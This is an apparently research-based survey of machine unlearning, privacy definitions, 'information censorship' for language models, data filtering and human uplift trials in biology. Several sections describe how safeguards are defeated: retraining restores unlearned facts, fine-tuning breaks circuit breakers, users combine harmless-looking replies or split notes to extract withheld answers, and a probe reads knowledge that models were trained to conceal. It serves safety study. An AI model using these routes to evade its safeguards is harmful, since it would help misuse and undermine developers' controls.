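Choosing a reference model is difficult because developers train language models in stages, first on general text, then on instructions, safety and particular skills, and the order affects the weights. Yu and colleagues study linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. They train one model on data set A and then B, and another on B and then A, which gives the two somewhat different weights. They prove that each step of gradient ascent then enlarges the part of the difference that lies along the forget set. The gap between the models' predictions therefore eventually grows exponentially, and no single reference model can be close to both. If the growth factor is 1.1 per step, the guaranteed average squared gap increases about 14,000-fold over 50 steps.

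The theorem holds only after enough steps, but too much gradient ascent damages a model badly, so in practice developers stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained each base model on the same four data sets in four different orders, then tried to make the models unlearn one set, safety examples that had taught them to refuse requests. Results for the different orders diverged after a few updates. With gradient ascent on a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the safety stage had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Across the orders, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 per cent.

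Yu and colleagues conclude that a retrained model is an ill-posed target for local methods. Their experiments leave out methods that use the retained data, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that come with certificates based on stronger assumptions, so a developer who kept the training history and the data has other options.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* identifies a more basic obstacle for methods that have only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose a program learns a threshold by returning the smallest number with a positive label. A data set with positive labels at 10 and 20 and another with positive labels at 10 and 90 both give a threshold of 10. After the 10 is deleted, retraining gives 20 for the first and 90 for the second. An unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must treat them alike, and its answer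 cannot be close to both 20 and 90. If N data sets give the same model but retraining after the deletion gives well-separated results, ε must be at least about the natural logarithm of N, or 6.9 for a thousand data sets.

Such a method can work only if the model stores information it would otherwise have discarded. For the threshold program, the paper constructs data for which the ordinary result carries log(N/n) bits about the training set, where n is the number of examples and N is now the number of possible positions. Supporting requests to delete up to m examples takes roughly m times as many bits. With 64 positions for each example, the ordinary result carries 6 bits, and supporting up to 100 deletions takes about 600. In another construction, the ordinary model is all zeros and carries no information about its data, but to support even single deletions it would have to carry an amount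 that grows with the size of the data set.

This is awkward for privacy, because a model that can forget any of its records on request may have to store more about all of them. The result does not rule out methods that store the retained data, or some substitute for it. It also leaves open what happens with large language models, which already memorise a good deal of their training text. Nobody has shown whether a method could use what they memorise for certified deletion.

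Both results concern repairs made after training. Filtering the data beforehand avoids them, but the developer must then identify the forget set before paying for training.

### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only to removing the training influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the standard. They give other names to the other methods that researchers call unlearning. Lowering the probability of certain outputs is suppression, scrambling a model's internal calculations is obfuscation, and replacing one fact with another is editing. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" is refusal, and filters that leave the weights alone are interventions at the time of use. Under this scheme, a lower score on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous questions, shows that a capability has been suppressed, because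 no well-defined part of the training data corresponds to the questions.

Their reason is partly practical. Researchers often count a method as successful if the model stops giving the expected answers, so a model that refuses everything can get a perfect score while behaving nothing like a retrained one. A model that keeps too much can also pass. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning data without the right to use it. After "unlearning", the model can no longer answer the questions in that data set, but it still solves other hard problems with the skill it acquired from them. Yoon and colleagues would accept the remaining skill only if a model retrained without the data also had it.

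Comparing a model with one that never saw the data works well for stolen data, because the owner objects to the use of the data. For hazardous knowledge, the comparison can rank models wrongly by safety. A model that exactly matches the reference model counts as perfectly unlearned, even if the reference model learned enough from ordinary textbooks to help a poisoner. A model that still has the knowledge but refuses to share it may be safer than that one until somebody finds a way past the refusals, though by this definition it has unlearned nothing.

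## Definitions that fix what the adversary already knows

A regulator concerned with total harm has to use Dalenius's comparison between what people know with access to a model and what they know without it. No useful system can limit the gain in knowledge for every possible adversary, but a system may still be able to limit it for some of them. A developer could list the adversaries it has in mind, specify what each already believes, and promise that none will learn much from the model. Privacy researchers developed several such definitions for databases, and others have since adapted the idea to language models.

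### A list of attackers

In *Pufferfish*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala ask an expert on the data, such as a hospital statistician, to make three choices. The expert first lists the possible secrets, such as "Bob has cancer", and then the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart. If the pairs include "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but not "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy", a release may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. Finally, the expert chooses a set of probability distributions over possible databases. Each distribution, θ, represents one attacker's beliefs about the data, including any outside information.

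A mechanism M meets the definition if, for every output ω, every listed pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, and every attacker θ in the set who is still unsure between them,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ],

and the inequality also holds with the secrets swapped. It follows that no output can change a listed attacker's odds between the two secrets by more than a factor of e^ε. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob has one of the two diseases and gives cancer a 25 per cent chance. With ε = 0.1, any output leaves that figure between 23.2 and 26.9 per cent. This is close to what Dalenius wanted, since it limits the change in a person's beliefs, but the promise covers only the attackers on the list.

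Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that if the list includes everybody, the definition requires any two databases to produce almost the same output. The output from a table with 10,000 cancer patients would have to nearly match the output from a table with none, so nobody could learn even roughly how many patients there were. Their 2011 paper, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, had already used this definition as an example of privacy without usefulness.

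Kifer and Machanavajjhala also consider a list with only one attacker, whose beliefs the publisher assumes to be correct. The publisher can then sometimes release exact counts, because such an attacker already expects roughly those numbers. But the definition guarantees little against attackers with different beliefs. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also point out that a publisher this sure of the distribution might as well release the distribution instead of the data.

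Their compromise, hedging privacy, allows attackers to hold any belief about how the records arose but mixes each belief with the publisher's best guess, which gets a small weight such as 0.001. Suppose the publisher expects 20 per cent of 1,000 people to smoke, an attacker expects 90 per cent, and about 200 people turn out to smoke. The publisher's guess fits the data so much better that it dominates the mixture despite its small weight, so the mechanism no longer has to guard against that attacker's belief. If the attacker's belief fits at least as well as the publisher's, the mixture stays close to it and the guarantee applies in full.

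### The attackers behind differential privacy

Attackers' beliefs don't appear in the definition of differential privacy, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that it is equivalent to a Pufferfish definition whose list of attackers contains everyone who thinks that people's records are independent. Such an attacker may know a great deal about each person but can't learn about one person from another's record. If the list also includes anyone who thinks that records are connected, some differentially private mechanisms will change that attacker's odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

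For example, suppose that ten housemates always catch flu together. Differential privacy adds enough noise to hide one case of flu, but an attacker who knows about the household is trying to tell ten cases from none. At ε = 0.1, the noisy count can change this attacker's odds by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 1.1 for a single case. That can turn an even chance into 73 per cent.

Earlier publications can also connect records. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a table whose publisher has already released the exact sum of each pair of adjacent cells, x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and so on. Anyone who learns one cell can calculate all the others. If the publisher later releases every cell with independent noise at ε = 0.1, each count has a typical error of about 14. But in a table of 100 cells, anyone can use the earlier sums to get a separate estimate of x₁ from each noisy count, and averaging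 the 100 estimates reduces the error to about 1.4.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes another common assumption, a "strong adversary" who knows every record except the target's. Differential privacy limits how much this adversary's odds can change. Someone who holds nearly the whole database has almost no general facts left to learn from it, and would already know the average height of Lithuanian women. A person who knows much less may change their beliefs about Terry Gross's height by much more.

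Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, allow the adversary any prior beliefs. They instead compare what an adversary with the same prior beliefs would conclude from an output computed from the full database and from one computed without one person's record. They prove that ε-differential privacy limits the difference between these two sets of updated beliefs to e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. For small ε, a form of the converse also holds. The limit becomes useless once ε reaches about 0.69, because it is then 1, and two probabilities can't differ by more than that.

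Under this result, both sets of beliefs may be far from what the adversary believed beforehand. In his slides for a 2015 workshop, *The Privacy of Secured Computations*, Adam Smith calls it "a naïve hope" that seeing an output won't change people's beliefs about someone. He gives Dwork and Naor's theorem as the reason.

### Relying on what adversaries don't know

If Facebook published the exact average income of its users, it would violate differential privacy, because someone who knew all but one of the incomes could calculate the last one. In practice, nobody knows millions of strangers' incomes. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) develops a definition that takes into account such limits on what an adversary knows.

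These definitions describe the adversary by a class of probability distributions over pairs (X, Z), where X is the database and Z is the auxiliary information. For every distribution in the class, the real output must be almost indistinguishable from what a simulator could produce from a "scrubbed" database, for example one without a particular person's record. If the class contains every distribution, the definition is equivalent to differential privacy. A smaller class allows some exact statistics to be published. Bassily and colleagues prove that publishing an exact sum is safe if the values vary independently over a bounded range, with no part of the range too unlikely, and the adversary doesn't know too many of them. The allowance for failure, δ, shrinks exponentially with the number of records the adversary doesn't know. If the database holds a million incomes, an adversary who knows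 half of them still has half a million unknown values, but one who knows all but one can find the last by subtracting the known incomes from the sum.

A release can violate Pufferfish privacy but satisfy coupled-worlds privacy. In one of Bassily and colleagues' examples, the records are either all very close to +1 or all very close to −1, depending on a single unknown value for the whole population. A study publishes only the sign. Under Pufferfish this violates everybody's privacy, including that of people who weren't in the study, because an attacker can now guess any person's record. It doesn't violate coupled-worlds privacy, since the study would have published the same sign without any one person. Bassily and colleagues prefer the coupled-worlds result because they share Bun and colleagues' view of general facts.

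For hazardous knowledge, the Pufferfish comparison is more useful, because comparing with a scrubbed database has the same weakness as comparing with the reference model.

Bassily and colleagues prove that, under coupled worlds, a mechanism that is safe against an adversary with certain auxiliary information is also safe against anyone with less, so a publisher only has to describe the best-informed realistic adversary. Pufferfish lacks this property. Someone who already knows the sign learns almost nothing when it is published, while someone who doesn't know it learns nearly everyone's record, so the list of adversaries has to include ignorant attackers as well as knowledgeable ones.

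### Leakage from a language model

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of comparison to language models. Most tests of a model's safeguards check whether it produced forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure what a user can infer from all of a model's replies together, because a user can sometimes work out a withheld answer from replies that are each acceptable.

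Their measure is called impermissible information leakage. Let p₀ be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀).

The result is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both multiply the probability by nine. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by p₁ so that a gain counts for more when the person ends up confident.

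| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

A novice choosing blindly among four options has a prior of 0.25, and an expert might have one of 0.85. A reply that brings both of them to 0.9 leaks more than 20 times as much to the novice. The same reply can be dangerous to give to a novice and nearly harmless to give to an expert, so calculating its leakage requires an assumption about who is asking. The measure covers only confidence in an answer, though, and the expert may be much more able to act on the last five percentage points than the novice is to act on a correct answer.

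Impermissible leakage counts only gains in forbidden beliefs. If a novice who started with four equally likely options becomes certain of a wrong one, the gain measured by mutual information is 1.39 nats, but the impermissible leakage is zero. Glukhov and colleagues consider this acceptable because the novice is now confident of something permissible. A developer could therefore meet the standard by having the model lie about dangerous subjects, which would also mislead honest users who asked the same questions.

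Glukhov and colleagues turn the measure into a guarantee by choosing a set of adversary priors, Φ, a number of questions, k, and a limit, ε. A censorship mechanism, which may change or withhold the model's replies, satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if the leakage, averaged over the randomness in the replies, is at most ε for every prior in Φ and every choice of k questions.

### Answering only some of the time

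Glukhov and colleagues' example of such a mechanism adapts randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions by adding chance to their answers. With probability t, the mechanism passes on the model's reply. Otherwise it returns a safe string, such as a blank, that reveals nothing about the forbidden answer. This multiplies the expected leakage by t, so to keep the leakage from one question within ε the developer sets

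t = ε / (worst-case leakage),

or t = 1 if the worst case is already below ε. If the worst case is 1.15 nats and ε = 0.1, t is about 0.087, and the model answers about 9 per cent of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion, because a blank reply is worth nothing to them.

The worst case is taken over all questions, so a developer who applied this mechanism everywhere would withhold 91 per cent of replies, even harmless ones such as those about bread. The proof seems to allow a separate t for each question, which would let the model always answer questions about bread, but the developer would then need to know how much every question leaks to everyone in Φ. Different rates would also reveal information, since users who got unusually many blanks on one subject could conclude that the developer considered it dangerous.

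Users can also ask many questions, each in a new conversation, so Glukhov and colleagues assume that the mechanism can't take earlier questions into account. Adapting a result about Pufferfish, they prove that the leakage from k questions is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the replies. Without that extra term, limiting the total leakage to 0.1 nats over 100 questions would require ε = 0.001 per question. With the same worst case, the model would answer about one question in 1,150.

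The extra term can be large. Suppose a model holds two permitted bits, each set by a separate coin toss, and the forbidden answer is their XOR. Either bit alone leaks nothing, so kε can be zero, but a user who gets both bits knows the forbidden answer. All the leakage is in the extra term, and even a strict limit on each reply does not prevent it. The term is zero if the replies are independent given the forbidden answer.

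The proof also assumes, though the definition doesn't say so, that the adversary's prior is correct on average, meaning that the adversary's belief after a reply, averaged over all possible replies, equals the belief beforehand. This assumption doesn't hold for a novice using a model that reliably gives the correct answer. Two independent replies that each triple the odds of the correct answer would take a novice from 25 to 50 and then to 75 per cent. By this reference's calculation, each reply alone leaks 0.35 nats, but together they leak 0.82, more than the 0.69 that the bound allows. The limit for a single question under randomised response does not depend on this assumption.

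Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that keeps the leakage from one question below ε, an honest user can learn no more than the sum of three quantities: ε, the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer, and the amount that the reply adds to an adversary's confidence in permitted conclusions. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of 16 equally likely antidotes to stock (4 bits of information). The forbidden answer is the identity of a toxin, and anyone who knew it could narrow the antidotes to two. Only 1 bit of uncertainty would remain, so the doctor can learn at most 1 bit plus the other two quantities. A baker asking about bread is not limited in this way, because knowing the toxin would not reduce the uncertainty about the baker's question.

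The theorem's limit applies for every forbidden question, so the forbidden question closest to the user's own has the greatest effect. People with legitimate work on the same subject as a forbidden question, such as doctors and safety inspectors, therefore lose the most.

### A set that includes everyone

Leakage has no upper limit as the prior approaches zero. If an adversary's probability for the correct answer rises from one in a million to 90 per cent, the leakage is 12.3 nats, and with ε = 0.1 the mechanism can answer only 0.8 per cent of the time. If it starts at one in a billion instead, the leakage is 18.6 nats and the mechanism can answer only 0.5 per cent of the time. Leakage rises slowly as the prior shrinks, but if Φ contains every possible prior, it has no finite worst case and the mechanism can never answer.

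Excluding very small priors doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary may have the kind of note that Dwork and Naor describe. In the coin example, a person with the note and a person without it both start with even odds on the removed item, but only the first can learn the item from the model. A list of starting probabilities doesn't distinguish them, so Φ has to specify how each person would interpret every possible reply, which depends on their auxiliary information.

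Suppose that Φ includes every way of interpreting a reply. Then for any yes-or-no question whose answer people can't predict, somebody in Φ holds a note that, combined with the answer, reveals a one-bit secret. That person's belief in the secret's true value rises from 0.5 to 1, a leakage of 0.69 nats. With ε = 0.1, the mechanism could answer the question only 14 per cent of the time. A longer reply could reveal a 20-bit secret and leak 13.9 nats, which would reduce the rate to 0.7 per cent. The mechanism would have to withhold almost everything informative that the model could say, whether or not it was related to the removed item.

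### Choosing the set

Kifer and Machanavajjhala leave the choice to an expert on the data, who needn't know anything about privacy theory. They argue that experts often make assumptions of this kind informally, and that a definition should make them explicit. In *Blowfish Privacy*, by He, Machanavajjhala and Ding (2014), the data publisher writes a policy that names the secrets and the facts about the data that people may already know. Smith's slides call general frameworks like Pufferfish and coupled worlds "tricky to instantiate".

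Definitions that fix what the adversary already knows are harder to apply to a language model. A chemist can say what other chemists know, but a list of adversaries also depends on who is likely to misuse the model and what documents they have, which chemists are not especially qualified to judge. A developer also has an interest in keeping the list short, because protecting against each difficult adversary makes the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues' definition works for any set of adversaries, and they don't say which set a developer should use. In their measurements, the adversary is a small language model, and its probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question serve as its beliefs. This gives exact numbers, but a small model is a poor substitute for a person, because it may have been trained on more chemistry than most people have read and still be worse at using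 it.

Suppose a developer assumes that everyone interested in a forbidden question already gives the correct answer at least a 50 per cent chance. A reply that raises this to 90 per cent leaks 0.53 nats, so to keep expected leakage within a promised limit of ε = 0.1, the model answers 19 per cent of the time. The expected leakage is then 0.22 nats for a novice with a prior of 25 per cent, about twice the limit, and 2.3 nats for someone with a prior of one in a million. In these cases the error grows gradually as the assumption gets further from the truth. Leaving out a person who has a note can be much worse, because the reply that completes the note may be one that the developer thought harmless and always allowed.

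Adversaries can also combine what they know. Bassily and colleagues prove that if a mechanism is safe for two sets of beliefs, it is also safe for a person who is unsure which of them is right. The result doesn't cover two people who share information. Suppose the note Y ⊕ W is split into two random-looking strings whose XOR is the note, and each string goes to a different person. Neither person can learn anything about Y from the model, so a developer could correctly judge each of them harmless, but together they can recover Y. Two users with 100 questions each can also ask 200 between them, and a developer who counts questions by account can't reliably tell that they are working together.

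Other publishers' releases cause a similar difficulty. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied adversaries who combine releases that different organisations have anonymised separately. Bassily and colleagues can guarantee that two releases are safe together only under extra conditions, including that the second is safe even against someone who already has the first. AI developers would therefore have to allow for the replies of every competing model, including models that don't exist yet. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't use information censorship at all, because users can run the model without the censorship mechanism.

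Glukhov and colleagues compare AI safety today with the early days of data privacy. Publishers used to remove names from a data set and assume this was enough, until linkage attacks identified people from the attributes that remained. Glukhov and colleagues think developers who filter individual replies are making the same mistake. Differential privacy offered a way to limit the added risk from a release, and the researchers hope their work will lead to a similar change in AI safety.

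The comparison is convincing as a description of the problem, but their solution, information censorship, still compares beliefs before and after a release, which differential privacy gave up doing. It therefore needs a list of adversaries, as Pufferfish does. A regulator who wants to limit total harm has to make such a list, and its quality will depend on evidence about what people already know and how much a model adds.

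## What outside information and model access add in experiments

To list the likely adversaries, a regulator has to know which parts of a removed item people already have, and how much better they do with a model than with what they would otherwise use. Some researchers study this by giving a model part of the removed information, through further training or in the prompt, and testing whether it recovers the rest. Others give people a task and compare a group that has a model with a group that does not.

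### Recovering some facts with the help of others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they trained the model again on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If the model's answers on the 157 improve, the method had only hidden those facts.

Retraining returned the answers almost to their original level. Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5 per cent. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that the model had learned in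 its original training, this rate was above 88 per cent with every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

The 88 per cent recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because the questions had four options and a model could score 25 per cent by guessing. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70 per cent, which is roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

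The result would mean little if the retraining itself taught the missing facts, so Deeb and Roger tested for this using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned any of these birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent on the held-back ones after training on the rest. To create a case where they knew the facts were still in the model, they also taught the birth years to one half of its layers and applied unlearning only to the other half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining soon brought it back to 83.

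Birthdays that a model learned in an extra stage late in training were easier to remove with ordinary unlearning methods. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Deeb and Roger warn that benchmarks that teach a model some facts and then make it forget them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

Their test can show that information remains in the model, but not that it has been removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the others.

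The attacker in this experiment needs to know only part of the removed subject, as many people who would misuse a model presumably do. Nothing like the contrived note in Dwork and Naor's proof is required. The retained facts do not help in guessing the missing ones, so the information must come from the weights. For these methods, the weaker claim that the item is absent from the weights was therefore already false.

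A more recent experiment, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives a model a question with several possible answers and reads from its internal states which one it treats as correct. When models were instructed or trained to conceal what they knew, the method still identified the right answer 63 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of concealment. After unlearning, its success rate fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer, most completely with RMU.

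RMU is also one of the methods that Deeb and Roger reversed. The two findings are compatible because Dingeto examines a model without changing it, while Deeb and Roger change it. Dingeto accepts that light retraining can bring some of the knowledge back and that a model trained to evade the test could defeat it. Unlearning may therefore leave a fact in a form that the model no longer uses but can quickly learn to use again. That might be good enough for a chatbot that users can only question, but it is much less reassuring for a model whose weights are public.

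### Models that never saw the text

Filtering the training data gives better protection against retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to hazardous biology. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which of those to keep. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of all documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

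The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. On the biology questions from WMDP, they performed at the level of chance when judging each answer separately. They did somewhat better when given all the options together, but multiple-choice scores are a poor guide because always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of the original questions right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

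Further training on the removed subject, with up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of text, largely failed to teach the filtered models what they had missed. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, quickly failed even when the further training used unrelated encyclopaedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

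O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text is a bigger barrier to an attacker than running 10,000 steps, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands at little extra cost. Their attack used a collection of 24,453 documents made for WMDP, whose developers spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions. A collection of really dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. If that is right, the protection from filtering depends on the attacker's auxiliary information. Filtering does not stop an attacker who already owns a large specialist library, but that person has less need of the model.

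A single relevant passage had much more effect when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

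This supports the argument in *UnUnlearning* that a user can put removed knowledge back through the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the user gains anything by doing so. O'Brien and colleagues required each question to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it, so a person who had the abstract could have answered without a model. They similarly argue that if a model can find the dangerous text by searching the web, so can the user, and the model probably adds little. That may not hold for a long or difficult text, which the model could also explain.

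The passage contained the whole answer, whereas Dwork and Naor's note is useless until someone combines it with permitted knowledge. A closer test would give people an incomplete hint and see whether they do better with a filtered model than with the hint alone, but nobody seems to have published one. In the existing experiments, either the outside information contains the answer or the answer is still in the weights. The theorem concerns the case where neither source contains the answer but the two together reveal it.

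### Facts that follow from other facts

Research on deducible facts comes closer to that case, though the model itself contains the facts needed for the deduction. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* tested its strict definition on an invented population of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. If Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband and Wyatt Ross's father, the rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child.

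The experiment trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove one family relationship at a time so that nobody could deduce it from the facts that remained. This can require removing more than ten other facts. Each of four unlearning methods had to remove at least 80 per cent of the facts that needed to go and keep at least 80 per cent of the others. None did both, and the best result kept 77 per cent of the other facts. The losses were mostly among the other family relationships. On the larger models, the best method kept only about 60 per cent of these, but more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts.

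Two later studies replaced the invented families with material closer to real use. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* accounted for facts that a model holds with only partial confidence, and used a powerful language model as the adversary trying to infer the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) used relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books and two recent models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. It compared removing the target fact alone, removing it with every supporting fact that a search had found, and removing it with the minimum set of facts needed to break every route to it.

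The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The first score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the method weakened the routes to the target. The second is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. The third is a reasoning score, which was 0.81 for Gemma and 0.90 for Qwen before unlearning.

| Model | Facts removed | Routes weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning |
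|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Target only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | Target only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | All supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

On Gemma, removing every supporting fact destroyed the model, while the careful cut left many routes usable. The cut worked better on Qwen but became less effective with more targets. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen, the average score for weakened routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The search for routes was also incomplete. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid routes, while a relationship map made from the books gave 2,794.

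Removing as few facts as possible has a further weakness, which these scores don't measure. The fewer facts a developer removes from each line of deduction, the more likely it is that one outside fact will complete it. For example, a model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Removing the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father would block this deduction but leave Ron's parentage in place. Someone who already knows who Ginny's father is could then ask the model who Ron's father is and conclude that the two are siblings.

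The method does offer some protection against this, perhaps by accident. It penalizes removing a fact more heavily when the model holds that fact confidently, so it tends to remove the doubtful ones. Those are presumably more obscure, so fewer outsiders know them. Nobody has measured how often people know the facts it removes, and the rate would differ greatly between a children's novel and a laboratory procedure.

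### Trials with people

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated alternative. A randomised trial measures it by randomly assigning who gets the model, so the two groups are alike on average in what they already know. The comparison has the same form as the one in Dwork and Naor's proof, where the adversary and the simulator hold the same note and only the adversary has access. However, the proof uses the worst possible note, while a trial averages over whatever its participants already know.

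*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

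The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measurements slightly favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without models, and it finished about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis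 would.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The trial was too small for the rates they observed, at which it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' records give some idea of what went wrong. Models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices could not easily recognise the errors. Participants with a model asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

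Results on written and computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four question sets with expert results available for comparison. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

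The study also has weaknesses. Some participants had experience testing language models, a few found questions and answers online, and everyone knew which group they were in. Even so, the difference between a factor of 4 on paper and perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory is large, and both studies used models from about the same time. One likely reason is that novices in a laboratory also need manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which written advice conveys poorly. If so, removing knowledge from those models would have prevented little of what the laboratory group achieved. Models have improved a great deal since, and no public laboratory trial seems to have tested the 2026 ones.

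### What novices reveal about experts

Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, which by design excluded those most likely to already know part of a procedure. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and use a correct answer immediately. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason their results look so much weaker than reports of models speeding up trained researchers.

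Expertise could also reduce the gain. Someone who already knows the procedure learns nothing from hearing it again, and under Glukhov and colleagues' measure, the same reply leaks far more to a novice. An expert's gain depends on whether they lack one piece that the model can supply. An expert who knows everything except one temperature is very close to the adversary in Dwork and Naor's proof, and a trial of novices includes hardly anyone like that.

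Even a trial that included such people could easily miss them, because its results are averages. Suppose that one person in a hundred holds notes that a model can complete, and that these people would certainly fail without the model and certainly succeed with it. A group of 77 has a 46 per cent chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the group's success rate rises by 1.3 percentage points, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from luck. A null result for novices therefore gives some reassurance about large numbers of unskilled people, but almost none about a few people with unusual documents.

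A developer could recruit experts, give them incomplete notes and compare those who have a model with those who do not. Experts are scarcer and more expensive than students, and for dangerous subjects the researchers would have to write the notes themselves or find a harmless procedure that is equally difficult. Hong and colleagues showed that a stand-in can be used, though there is some doubt about whether the result applies to the dangerous process.

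### One model against several alternatives

Uplift cannot be calculated without specifying what the model is compared with. The table gives invented figures for a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, which is 7.5 per cent with a new model and the internet.

| Alternative | Chance with the alternative | Chance with the new model, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| No tools at all | 0.1% | 75 times |
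| The internet without AI | 5% | 1.5 times |
| A version of the model trained on filtered data, with the internet | 6% | 1.25 times |
| An existing model that anyone can download, with the internet | 7% | 1.07 times |

A rule that no model may raise the chance by more than 30 per cent would block this model under the first two comparisons and allow it under the other two, even though the model is the same in all four.

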